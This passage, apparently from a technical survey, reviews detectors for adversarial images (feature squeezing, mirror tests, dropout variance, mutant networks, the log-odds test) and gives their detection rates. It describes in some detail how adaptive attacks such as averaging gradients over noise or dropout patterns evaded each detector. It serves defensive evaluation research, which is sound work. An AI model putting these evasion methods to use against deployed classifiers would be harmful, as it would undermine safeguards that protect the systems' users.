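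Squeezing also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, from 94.8% to 89.3% for the 2 by 2 median filter on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues advise against relying on the squeezed prediction alone, both for this reason and because an attacker can exploit squeezing. If the attacker sets every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, the image looks like a plain grey square, but one-bit rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the squeezed and unsqueezed predictions easily exposes this trick.

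### The score and its threshold

For squeezers $S_1, \dots, S_m$, the suspicion score is the largest prediction shift that any of them causes:

$$s(x) = \max_k \sum_c \big|p_c(x) - p_c(S_k(x))\big|$$

The sum is the $L_1$ distance between the two lists of probabilities. Taking the maximum makes sense because different squeezers undo different attacks, and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. But a single squeezer can cause a false alarm if it damages an ordinary image.

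Suppose an attacker has disguised a dog as a cat, and a classifier with three classes gives these predictions:

| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Fox | $L_1$ distance from the input's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
| Five-bit colour | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Median filter | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.40 |
| Non-local means | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

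The score is 1.40, and the median filter alone determines it. An average of the three distances would be only 0.73.

Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that no more than 5% of ordinary images exceed. It was 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet, so the detector would flag the attacked dog image at either the CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet threshold. If the classifier is certain of a label, a shift of 1.14 means that the label's probability has fallen by 57 percentage points. On photographs, the detector therefore responds mainly when the label changes or nearly changes, while on digits a fall of 0.15 percentage points is enough.

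Some later comparisons use only part of the detector. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes feature squeezing as a baseline with only a 2 by 2 median filter and a threshold that allows 20% false alarms.

### Detection by attack

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues attacked 100 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They used the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods; DeepFool, which looks for the smallest successful change by treating the classifier as locally linear; and JSMA, which makes large changes to a few influential pixels. They also ran three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which respectively minimise the largest pixel change, the total length of the change and the number of changed pixels. They ran the Carlini-Wagner and JSMA attacks with two targets, the next class in the list and the least likely class. They used half of the ordinary and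 adversarial images to set the threshold and the other half to test the detector.

The table gives the detection rates for successful attacks. Where there are two figures, the first is for attacks that target the next class and the second is for attacks that target the least likely class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Basic iterative | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
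| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, largest change | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, total length | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, number of pixels | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | – |
| All successful attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False alarm rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

Each attack's figure is based on only about 50 images. The AUROC was 0.994 on MNIST, 0.957 on CIFAR-10 and 0.942 on ImageNet, but the detection rate fell quickly under stricter thresholds. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% on MNIST, the detector caught 78.8% of successful attacks, and at 1.28% on CIFAR-10 it caught 61.9%. At the same false alarm rates, MagNet, a similar detector that uses a trained neural network as its filter, caught 95.6% on MNIST and 50.5% on CIFAR-10.

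One-bit colour caught nearly everything on MNIST except the two Carlini-Wagner attacks that minimise the number of changed pixels. It caught about 56% of those, while the 3 by 3 median filter caught 89% of one and 100% of the other. On CIFAR-10, the 2 by 2 median filter caught 83.6% of attacks by itself, and adding the other two squeezers raised this by less than one point. No colour-depth setting caught more than 45%.

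On the two colour datasets, the detector surprisingly did worst against two of the earlier attacks, the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes, which mild squeezing cannot undo. That explanation fits the fast gradient sign method but not the basic iterative one. On CIFAR-10, the basic iterative attack made smaller changes than the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimizes the largest pixel change, both in largest pixel change and in Euclidean length. Yet the detector caught 55% of the basic iterative examples and at least 98% of the Carlini-Wagner ones.

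The choice of target may explain more. On both colour datasets, the three attacks with the lowest detection rates are the three that accept any wrong class. Targeted attacks aimed at the least likely class were always at least as easy to detect as those aimed at the next class. Kurakin and colleagues had found the same order when they photographed printed adversarial images, which most often undid the least-likely-class attack. An attacker who accepts any wrong class can choose one that the image already resembles, so squeezing may do less to restore the true label.

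The quality of the classifier matters as well. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a short earlier note, Xu and colleagues tested a 2 by 2 median filter on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was only 78.3% accurate. The AUROC was 0.871, and at a detection rate of 95%, the false alarm rate was 20%. They blamed the classifier, whose predictions were unstable even for ordinary images.

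### A mirror image as the second view

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compare the prediction for an image with the prediction for its mirror image $\tilde{x}$. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(x) = \sum_c p_c(x)\,\log\frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(\tilde{x})}$$

If the model gave the mirror image of the disguised dog the same probabilities as the median-filtered copy, the divergence would be about 1.16. Unlike the $L_1$ distance, the divergence has no upper limit, so it can be very large when the model's prediction for the mirror image contradicts a confident prediction.

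Most classifiers are trained on mirrored images as well as the originals. Bahat and colleagues found that this made no meaningful difference to how well the test worked on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They point out that such training teaches the classifier to label both versions correctly, but does not force it to give both the same probabilities when it is wrong.

Against untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks with $\kappa = 0$, the mirror test's AUROC ranged from 0.936 to 0.976 on three classifiers, two for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. Enlarging the image by 5% instead of mirroring it worked almost as well. Raising $\kappa$ to 8 on ImageNet made the attacks harder to detect by low confidence, but the mirror test remained close to perfect, probably because mirroring keeps the whole attack but moves it to the other side of the image, where its pixel pattern no longer fits the classifier's weaknesses.

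The same score also helps detect natural errors, which are ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, correct predictions tended to have the lowest divergence, natural errors a higher one and attacks the highest. The separation between correct predictions and natural errors was much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.852, barely above the 0.842 for confidence alone. Both kinds of alarm are useful to a defender who only wants to reject wrong labels, but identifying attackers requires a threshold above most of the natural errors.

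Bahat and colleagues raised the AUROC for detecting natural errors to 0.875 by training a small network on the logits of several transformed copies. They left this network out of their defence against attacks because an attacker can fool a second network in much the same way as the first.

### Attacks that get past the detectors

Xu and colleagues said in their short note that they had not considered attackers who adapt to the defence, and that such adaptation "appears to be non-trivial". A month later, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reported an adaptive attack that succeeded on every image tested.

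They modified the Carlini-Wagner attack to follow the gradients of two copies of the classifier at once, one that receives the image and one that receives its median-filtered version. Colour reduction has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the optimisation and instead checked each intermediate image after rounding. They restarted the attack from several random points and kept the least distorted image that had a wrong label and a score below 0.3076, the threshold of an early version of the detector. The table gives the average length of the changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

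| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2 by 2 median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector with both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter had caught the most attacks on photographs when the attacker didn't account for it, but it gave almost no protection when the attacker did. Getting past the full detector required a change to the image about three times as long. On CIFAR-10, this change still averages only about 3/255 per pixel value. On MNIST, a length of 4.76 is equivalent to turning 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white, which is easier to see.

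The attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the original photographs, whereas the detector expects attacked images to score higher. Both averages are far below the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues later chose for CIFAR-10, although that detector includes non-local means, which He and colleagues did not attack.

An attacker probably needs even smaller distortions than these. On CIFAR-10, evading the full detector took less distortion than surviving colour reduction alone. An image that evades the full detector should normally survive colour reduction too, so the attack on colour reduction must have missed images with less distortion. He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one, though they acknowledge in the published version that future work may find an effective combination.

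Xu and colleagues responded in their conference paper by running the attack against their newer MNIST detector, whose threshold of 0.0029 is about a hundred times stricter. The attack's success rate fell to 68% when any wrong class would do, 44% when the target was the next class and 24% when it was the least likely one. They also said that many of the successful images looked suspicious or unrecognisable. When they limited the change per pixel to 0.3, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. However, they applied this limit by clipping the finished adversarial images, whereas a competent attacker would have optimised within it from the start.

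They also made the squeezer random by drawing the one-bit cutoff from a normal distribution around 0.5, which lowered the attack success rates to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attack designed for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised the rates to 47%, 35% and 29%, but with larger changes to the images. This attack is a small version of expectation over transformation, with three fixed transformations instead of random draws. Xu and colleagues conceded that they could not guarantee that an adaptive attacker would fail and that the question needed more work, but maintained that the detector makes the attacker's task considerably harder.

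Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the same detector without designing an attack around it. Xu and colleagues had run the Carlini-Wagner attacks at $\kappa = 10$, and Sharma and Chen raised $\kappa$. They also tried the elastic-net attack, a variant that adds a penalty on the sum of all pixel changes, which tends to concentrate them in fewer pixels. On MNIST, they used the same classifier, squeezers and threshold as Xu and colleagues, so the results are directly comparable. An attack succeeds if it fools the classifier and escapes detection, and the average length of successful changes is in brackets.

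| Attack on the MNIST detector | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack of He and colleagues, run by Xu and colleagues | 68% (2.80) | 44% (4.14) | 24% (4.67) |
| Elastic-net, $\kappa = 10$ | 24% (2.29) | 7% (3.11) | 7% (3.48) |
| Elastic-net, $\kappa = 20$ | 80% (2.77) | 65% (3.75) | 78% (4.12) |
| Elastic-net, $\kappa = 30$ | 95% (3.26) | 97% (4.45) | 93% (4.77) |

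At $\kappa = 20$, the plain attack succeeded more often than the adaptive one and made slightly smaller changes. The two groups used different samples of 100 images, but the gap for the least likely class is much too large to result from that difference. The low success rates that Xu and colleagues reported are due more to the weakness of their adaptive attack than to the strength of the detector.

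On CIFAR-10, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 32% of the time at $\kappa = 10$, with an average perturbation length of 0.27. At $\kappa = 50$ it succeeded 96% of the time with a length of 1.42, or about 6.5/255 per pixel value. Sharma and Chen judged the distortion minimal, though more apparent in targeted attacks. The basic iterative method reached 100% success, but its largest pixel changes averaged 18/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 out of 1 on MNIST, where the distortion was clearly visible. These results are consistent with a flat decision boundary.

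Bahat and colleagues tested their own detector against an attacker with full knowledge of it. They treated "adversarial" as an extra class of the classifier and ran a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined system, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. On ImageNet, the attack evaded the mirror test every time. Its average distortion was 1.64 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 0.75 for a plain attack, and neither distortion is visible.

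They then sharpened the probabilities by dividing all logits by a temperature of 0.12 before the softmax, which makes the gaps between logits about eight times as large. The attack now succeeded only 53% of the time and needed a distortion of 7.54, which is easy to see. Attacks that accepted any wrong class still succeeded with a distortion of about 1.4.

The sharpened softmax may have hindered the attacker's optimisation more than it protected the classifier, because once one class has a clear lead, the output barely changes and the gradient almost vanishes. An attacker could avoid this by optimising at the normal temperature until the classifier assigns both the image and its mirror image to the wrong class by a wide margin. The divergence would then be small at either temperature. Bahat and colleagues do not report such an attack.

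## Dropout uncertainty: entropy when the network is randomised

A defender can also randomly change the network instead of the image. Small changes shift the network's decision boundaries, so an image close to a boundary should change label more often than one far away, as it does when noise is added to the image.

Dropout is an easy way to randomise a network. During training, it randomly switches off some of the network's units at every step, often half of those in a layer, so that the network learns not to depend on any single unit. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. If the defender leaves it on, each run uses different units and gives a slightly different prediction for the same image.

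Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector from this. They run the network $T = 50$ times and compute

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|p_i\|_2^2 - \|\bar p\|_2^2$$

where $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$ and $\bar p$ is their average. This is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. It is 0 if every run gives the same prediction, and 0.48 for two runs that give (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99).

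Their second measure is a density estimate, which checks whether the image resembles the training images of the class that the network assigned to it. With $\phi$ for the features at the last hidden layer and $X_t$ for the training images of the predicted class $t$, it is

$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\big(-\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how close two images must be to count as neighbours. A dog disguised as an aeroplane should have few close neighbours among the aeroplanes. A logistic regression combines the two measures into one suspicion score. Feinman and colleagues fitted it to attacked training images, so this detector needs examples of attacks, which feature squeezing does not.

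### Results against plain attacks

They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The ordinary images included copies with random noise about as large as the attack's changes, so the detector could not succeed merely by detecting a disturbance. They ran two versions of the basic iterative method, one that stops as soon as the predicted label changes and one that continues well past that point.

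| Attack | Variance higher than the original's, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | AUROC of both measures, MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 92.2% | 74.7% | 0.906 | 0.722 | 0.890 |
| Basic iterative, stops early | 99.2% | 83.4% | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| Basic iterative, continues | 60.7% | 4.0% | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
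| Carlini-Wagner, number of pixels | 98.5% | 92.9% | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| All attacks | – | – | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.902 |

On CIFAR-10, letting the iterative attack continue reversed the dropout signal, so that only 4% of the attacked images had a higher variance than their originals. High variance therefore can't explain the AUROC of 0.954 for this attack. The density estimate fell for 98.8% of these images and probably contributed most to their detection.

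### Ten detectors under adaptive attack

Carlini and Wagner tested the two measures as separate detectors, along with eight others. Dropout variance detected 75% of plain Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class whose logit rises with $U$. The detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced this to the loss function. The variance is computed from probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance it against the size of the change to the image.

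They then left $U$ out of the attack altogether. They drew $K$ copies of the network, each with a fixed dropout pattern, and minimised the sum of the usual Carlini-Wagner losses $\ell_j$ over all of them:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_j(x+\delta)$$

If all the copies give the attacker's label, a new copy very probably will too, and the variance will be small. This attack is expectation over transformation with random networks instead of random transformations. It succeeded 98% of the time.

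Evading the detector raised the average length of the change on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.68, at which point people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 the length rose about fivefold to 1.1, or roughly 5/255 per pixel value, which Carlini and Wagner judged imperceptible.

None of the other nine detectors did as well on both datasets. Two that learn to recognise attacked images, one with an extra output class and one with a second network, increased the change an attacker needed by only about 10% on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10. A third, which reads the classifier's hidden layers, increased it by 34% on CIFAR-10. Blurring the image before classification added nothing, because an attacker can treat the blur as one more layer of the network. On MNIST, the density estimate required a slightly larger change than dropout did, with an average length of 3.81. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against plain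 attacks, and 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals.

Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density in 92.4% of their Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, but the two groups used different networks and different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues' version limits the number of changed pixels, and its changes averaged 2.70 in length, over ten times as long as those of a minimal attack.

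Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. An image that fools nearly every dropout pattern is much like one that fools a network the attacker has never seen, and on CIFAR-10 fooling an unseen network takes changes about four times as large as usual even without the detector. The detector thus removes most of the advantage of knowing the network's parameters. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

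They concluded more generally that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. Several detectors relied on features specific to particular attacks or datasets. One used the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always black in the originals but not after a standard attack. They advised researchers to test defences with strong iterative attacks and an adaptive attack, use other datasets besides MNIST, and report the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

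### Mutual information and entropy

Smith and Gal offered a reason why dropout variance works. Replacing $\log p$ with its first-order approximation, $p - 1$, in the formula for mutual information gives exactly $U$, so Feinman and colleagues had in effect been measuring disagreement between runs.

Entropy behaves differently, because a confident wrong label lowers it. Smith and Gal tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained the last layers of an ImageNet network with dropout and ran it 20 times per image. The table gives AUROCs at a budget of 5. The ordinary images again include noisy copies.

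| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy of the mean, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Fast gradient | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |

Under the iterative attacks, the network's predictions were far more certain for attacked images than for ordinary ones. Smith and Gal suspect that many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network, which raises entropy but not mutual information. Flagging *low* entropy would have given an AUROC of 0.929 against the basic iterative method, compared with 0.728 for mutual information. But a defender would have to know in advance that the attack would push images far past the decision boundary.

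They also found that dropout can miss meaningless inputs. When they generated digit-like images from a two-dimensional map of MNIST, some regions of the map produced nonsense that the network still labelled confidently in run after run. Combining several separately trained dropout networks fixed this in some of the regions. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports a related failure on small generated datasets, where dropout variance stayed roughly constant away from the training data. The variance should grow there according to the theory that Feinman and colleagues relied on, which treats dropout as an approximation to a Gaussian process.

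The mutual information results are now in doubt. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind several earlier claims, including Smith and Gal's, that Bayesian networks resist or detect attacks. (These networks have random parameters, and dropout is an approximation to them that takes little compute.) After they fixed implementation errors in the code, the evidence of robustness disappeared. In their own tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, detection failed even against plain attacks, for dropout and for three more elaborate methods. Those tests rejected inputs by the entropy of the mean, which Smith and Gal had already found misleading, so they bear less directly on mutual information, but the AUROC of 0.728 is still unreliable.

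Other detectors measure the effect of randomness inside the network, where an attacker who only wants a confident label has less reason to control it. Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, compare the spread of an input's hidden-layer outputs over random runs with the spread for training images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the difference appeared mainly in the deeper layers for PGD and in the earlier ones for the Carlini-Wagner attack, so they use example attacks to choose the layers. *USAD* (2026) measures how features vary across a batch of inputs and how widely each input's features spread under Gaussian noise.

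### Counting label changes across altered networks

In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) count labels instead of comparing probabilities. They make slightly damaged copies of the classifier, called mutants, and keep those with at least 90% of its accuracy. They then compute the flip rate over these mutants instead of over random views.

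Four kinds of change produced the mutant networks: replacing some weights with random values, shuffling a neuron's weights, swapping neurons within a layer, and reversing the sign of a neuron's weights. Sign reversal had the highest detection rates. It altered about 12 of 236 neurons in the MNIST network and 40 of 7,914 in the CIFAR-10 one. On CIFAR-10, ordinary images that the network had labelled correctly changed label in 5% of mutants, and attacked images did so in 22% to 48%, depending on the attack. On MNIST, the figures were 4% for correctly labelled ordinary images and 28% to 59% for attacked ones. Ordinary images that the network had mislabelled also changed label in about a third of the mutants on both datasets.

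After each mutant, the detector compares how likely the label changes so far would be under a flip rate slightly above the threshold and under one slightly below. It stops when one likelihood is 19 times the other, which is meant to hold each kind of error to about 5%. With sign reversal, it caught 96.4% of adversarial inputs on MNIST after 74 mutants on average and 90.6% on CIFAR-10 after 86.

Those detection rates came with false alarm rates of 10.3% and 26%. Wang and colleagues set the threshold close to the average flip rate of ordinary images, so an ordinary image only had to be somewhat less stable than average to cause an alarm. The 5% error bound covers mistakes in judging which side of the threshold an image's flip rate is on, but many ordinary images really do have flip rates above the threshold.

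They also compared sign reversal with an earlier detector that counts label changes under random changes to the input, and neither was better overall. On CIFAR-10, altering the network gave a higher AUROC against JSMA (0.973 against 0.875) and Carlini-Wagner attacks (0.926 against 0.839). Altering the input did better against the fast gradient sign method (0.910 against 0.896) and attacks built on a substitute network (0.925 against 0.874).

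Wang and colleagues explain their results by saying that most adversarial inputs lie close to the decision boundary, but they tested no attack designed to finish far beyond it. They also report no adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack on dropout would apply directly, with mutants in place of dropout patterns. Because a usable mutant takes between one and sixteen seconds to make, Wang and colleagues suggest preparing a set in advance. An attacker who obtained that set could attack the exact networks the detector uses.

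### When entropy rises and when it falls

With two classes, entropy depends only on the size of the margin, whichever class is ahead. A clean image with a margin of 5 has an entropy of 0.04. As an attack on it proceeds, the margin shrinks to 0, where entropy peaks at 0.69, and then grows again in favour of the wrong class. The attacked image has higher entropy than the original only while the wrong label's margin is below 5. At a margin of 10, its entropy is about 0.0005.

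This accounts for the reversal that Feinman and colleagues saw when their iterative attack continued past the boundary. Schweighofer and colleagues found the same difference between attacks. They trained ensembles of ten networks on four datasets and attacked one network from each ensemble with a budget of 8/255. The single-step fast gradient sign method raised the attacked network's entropy, and PGD lowered it. Against PGD, the attacked network's entropy did worse than guessing when they assumed that adversarial inputs are more uncertain, but better than any other measure they tried when they assumed the opposite.

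More recent work on strong attacks mostly finds that they lower entropy. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports lower entropy on attacked inputs for most of 16 datasets, and *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) builds a defence on the assumption that adversarial inputs have low entropy. In one exception, *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), the dropout uncertainty of one example rose from 0.278 to 0.555 as the attack budget grew from 0.001 to 0.05.

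With several random networks, the attack also has to succeed against most of them before the entropy of their mean prediction falls. In the PGD experiment, the attacked network's own entropy fell but the ensemble's rose slightly, and measures of disagreement between the networks detected the attack best. Those measures had done worse than entropy against the fast gradient sign method. Schweighofer and colleagues expect similar results from an attack on the whole ensemble, because adversarial inputs often transfer between similar networks. That seems doubtful. The other nine networks disagreed partly because the attack did not target them, and Carlini and Wagner removed this kind of disagreement by attacking many dropout patterns at once.

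An attacker can also control the uncertainty directly. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) describes a search for the smallest change to an image that makes a Gaussian process classifier over 95% confident in a wrong label, without making it more uncertain than it was on the original. Almost all the resulting images looked similar to the originals. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports attacks that increase or decrease entropy. Increasing it was easier, so an attacker could also make a detector produce many false alarms.

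Schweighofer and colleagues point out that flagging low entropy is no safer, because an attacker can limit how far the entropy moves from its original value. In the two-class example, the attacker can keep the entropy exactly the same as before the attack by stopping when the wrong label's margin reaches 5.

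## The log-odds test under Gaussian noise

Flip rate and entropy measure how much a prediction changes under noise, but not which class it moves toward. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses this direction to detect adversarial inputs. The detector adds noise to the input many times and measures how much each other class's score rises relative to the predicted class's score. If a class's relative score rises far more than it usually does for ordinary images with the same label, the detector flags the input and proposes that class as the true label.

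### The statistic and its threshold

Let $a$ be the predicted class and $b$ any other class. The log-odds of $b$ against $a$ are the difference between their logits:

$$d_{ab}(x) = z_b(x) - z_a(x) = \log\frac{p_b(x)}{p_a(x)}$$

They are negative as long as $a$ is ahead. Noise $\eta$ shifts them by

$$g_{ab}(x,\eta) = d_{ab}(x+\eta) - d_{ab}(x)$$

A positive shift means that $b$ has gained on $a$. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so a shift that is normal for one pair may be suspicious for another. To allow for this, the defender takes the training images of class $a$, adds noise to each of them many times, and records the mean $\mu_{ab}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ab}$ of the shift for every $b$. For a new input, the detector standardises each shift and averages over $N$ noisy copies:

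$$\bar g_{ab}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_{ab}(x,\eta_i)-\mu_{ab}}{\sigma_{ab}}$$

It flags the input if any class exceeds its threshold $\tau_{ab}$:

$$\max_{b \neq a}\big(\bar g_{ab}(x) - \tau_{ab}\big) \ge 0$$

Suppose a three-class classifier's logits for an input are 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for fox, and their averages over the noisy copies are 7, 5 and 3. The table shows the test's calculations, using invented calibration values.

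| Class | Log-odds against cat | Average under noise | Shift | Mean and standard deviation for ordinary cats | Standardised shift | Threshold | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −5 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fox | −8 | −4 | 4 | 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The detector flags the input because of the dog class. Fox gained more, but it usually gains about that much when noise is added to a picture of a cat. The label may still be cat in every noisy copy. The flip rate is then 0, and a detector that only counts label changes would not flag the input.

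Each ordered pair of classes has its own mean, standard deviation and threshold, which makes 90 sets of values for CIFAR-10 and 999,000 for ImageNet. Roth and colleagues chose the thresholds that detected the most attacks while keeping false alarms below 1% on held-out images. Those images included attacked ones, so the thresholds depend on the attack used for calibration, although Roth and colleagues describe the detector as independent of the attack.

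The full detector uses Gaussian, uniform and Bernoulli (two-valued) noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies for each combination of type and strength, and takes a majority vote. A single well-chosen combination with fewer copies did almost as well and ran about ten times faster.

### Why the true class gains

In a linear classifier, this test would not work at all. Noise can push an image across a flat boundary, as calculated earlier, but it raises and lowers each logit equally often, so the average shift is zero for ordinary and attacked images alike. The signal has to come from curvature. If the logits are smooth and the noise is weak and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average shift is approximately

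$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_{ab}(x,\eta)\big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 d_{ab}}{\partial x_j^2}$$

This is positive where the lead of $a$ over $b$ is at a peak. An attack such as PGD searches for pixel changes that make the wrong class's lead as large as possible, so a random step away from the resulting image usually reduces that lead.

Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks find changes that overfit to the exact image, so that noise partly undoes them and moves the log-odds back towards the true class. They support this with measurements on CIFAR-10, where an attack moved the features at the network's last layer much further than random noise of about the same length did. Adding noise to the attacked images then moved their features more strongly along the line between the wrong class and the true one than it moved the features of ordinary images along any such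 line.

They also found that attacked images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than ordinary ones, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. The attacked images were therefore not unstable merely because they had barely crossed the boundary. But at a budget of 8/255, the distance from an attacked image to its original was only 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset, so noise is more likely to change the prediction to the original class than to any other.

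As the noise increased, the probability of the true class at first rose faster than that of any other class, but it never became the highest. Classifying the noisy image would therefore not have recovered the true label in general. The log-odds show which class the prediction is moving toward, even if that class never becomes the most probable.

### What the proofs cover

Roth and colleagues state in their abstract that they give conditions under which detection is "guaranteed to be effective". The paper's three propositions are all about how an attack moves the features. The logit of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of last-layer features and $w_c$ is that class's weight vector. Let $t$ be the true class and $a$ the attacker's.

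- If the attacker could change the features directly, the best change would point along $w_a - w_t$. Any part of the change perpendicular to that direction leaves the log-odds between the two classes as they were, so the attacker can drop it. This requires that whenever a change is allowed, its component along any direction is allowed too.
- Any change that turns the label from $t$ to $a$ must have a component along $w_a - w_t$ that is not negative.
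- A real attacker can change only pixels. If the attacker converts a desired change in the features into a change in the pixels by using the network's gradients, a small enough step brings the features closer to the target, provided the step points at least roughly the right way. Gradient attacks such as PGD do nearly this when the network starts out confident of the true class.

Together, these results explain why a standard attack leaves a trace along $w_a - w_t$, but they don't involve noise. The detector also relies on the conjecture about overfitting, that noise shrinks this trace more than it shrinks the lead of an ordinary image's label. The guarantee therefore holds only for attacks that noise partly undoes.

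### Detection and correction

Roth and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD, using perturbations of up to 8/255, and five ImageNet networks with perturbations of up to 2/255. On ImageNet, the log-odds test detected 99.6% to 99.9% of attacks, with false alarm rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. The best CIFAR-10 result was 99.1% detection with 0.2% false alarms. Feature squeezing, an older detector, had caught only 55% of basic iterative attacks on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet.

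The same statistic can correct the label. The simplest rule replaces the predicted class with the one that exceeds its threshold by the most, which is dog in the example. Roth and colleagues got better results by training a small logistic regression for each predicted class on the standardised shifts of the other classes. The regression helps most when several classes exceed their thresholds by similar amounts. Correction raised the best network's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.2 percentage points.

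They trained the correction on PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel, then tried two other attacks on the seven-layer network. Against PGD with a limit on the total length of the change, the detector caught 96.1% of adversarial inputs, and accuracy after correction was 92.9%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector caught 91.6%, accuracy after correction was 77.9%, and the false alarm rate rose to 4.8%.

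To simulate an attacker who knows about the noise, they computed each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the input, as Carlini and Wagner had done with dropout patterns. They also tried following gradients through the test itself, but found averaging more effective. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10, with false alarm rates in brackets. The last column gives the same network's accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, without a detector.

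| Network | Plain PGD, detected | Plain PGD, corrected accuracy | PGD averaged over noise, detected | PGD averaged over noise, corrected accuracy | Adversarial training, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.1% (0.2%) | 92.7% | 71.4% (4.5%) | 56.0% | 55.2% |
| Seven-layer | 95.0% (0.8%) | 89.5% | 75.5% (2.8%) | 56.6% | 44.4% |
| Four-layer | 93.8% (1.4%) | 67.6% | 81.3% (4.1%) | 56.5% | 40.4% |

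Roth and colleagues compared adversarial training with their own method's results under plain PGD, which makes their method look far better. But an attacker who runs PGD on an adversarially trained network knows the whole defence, so it is fairer to use their method's results under PGD averaged over noise. On the wide ResNet, this reduces the log-odds method's advantage from 37.5 points to less than one, although the method is still more accurate on ordinary images (91.7% against 87.3%).

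They also concluded that an attacker who knows of the defence "cannot evade our detector", even though more than a quarter of the attacked images evaded it on the wide ResNet.

### Logit mimicry

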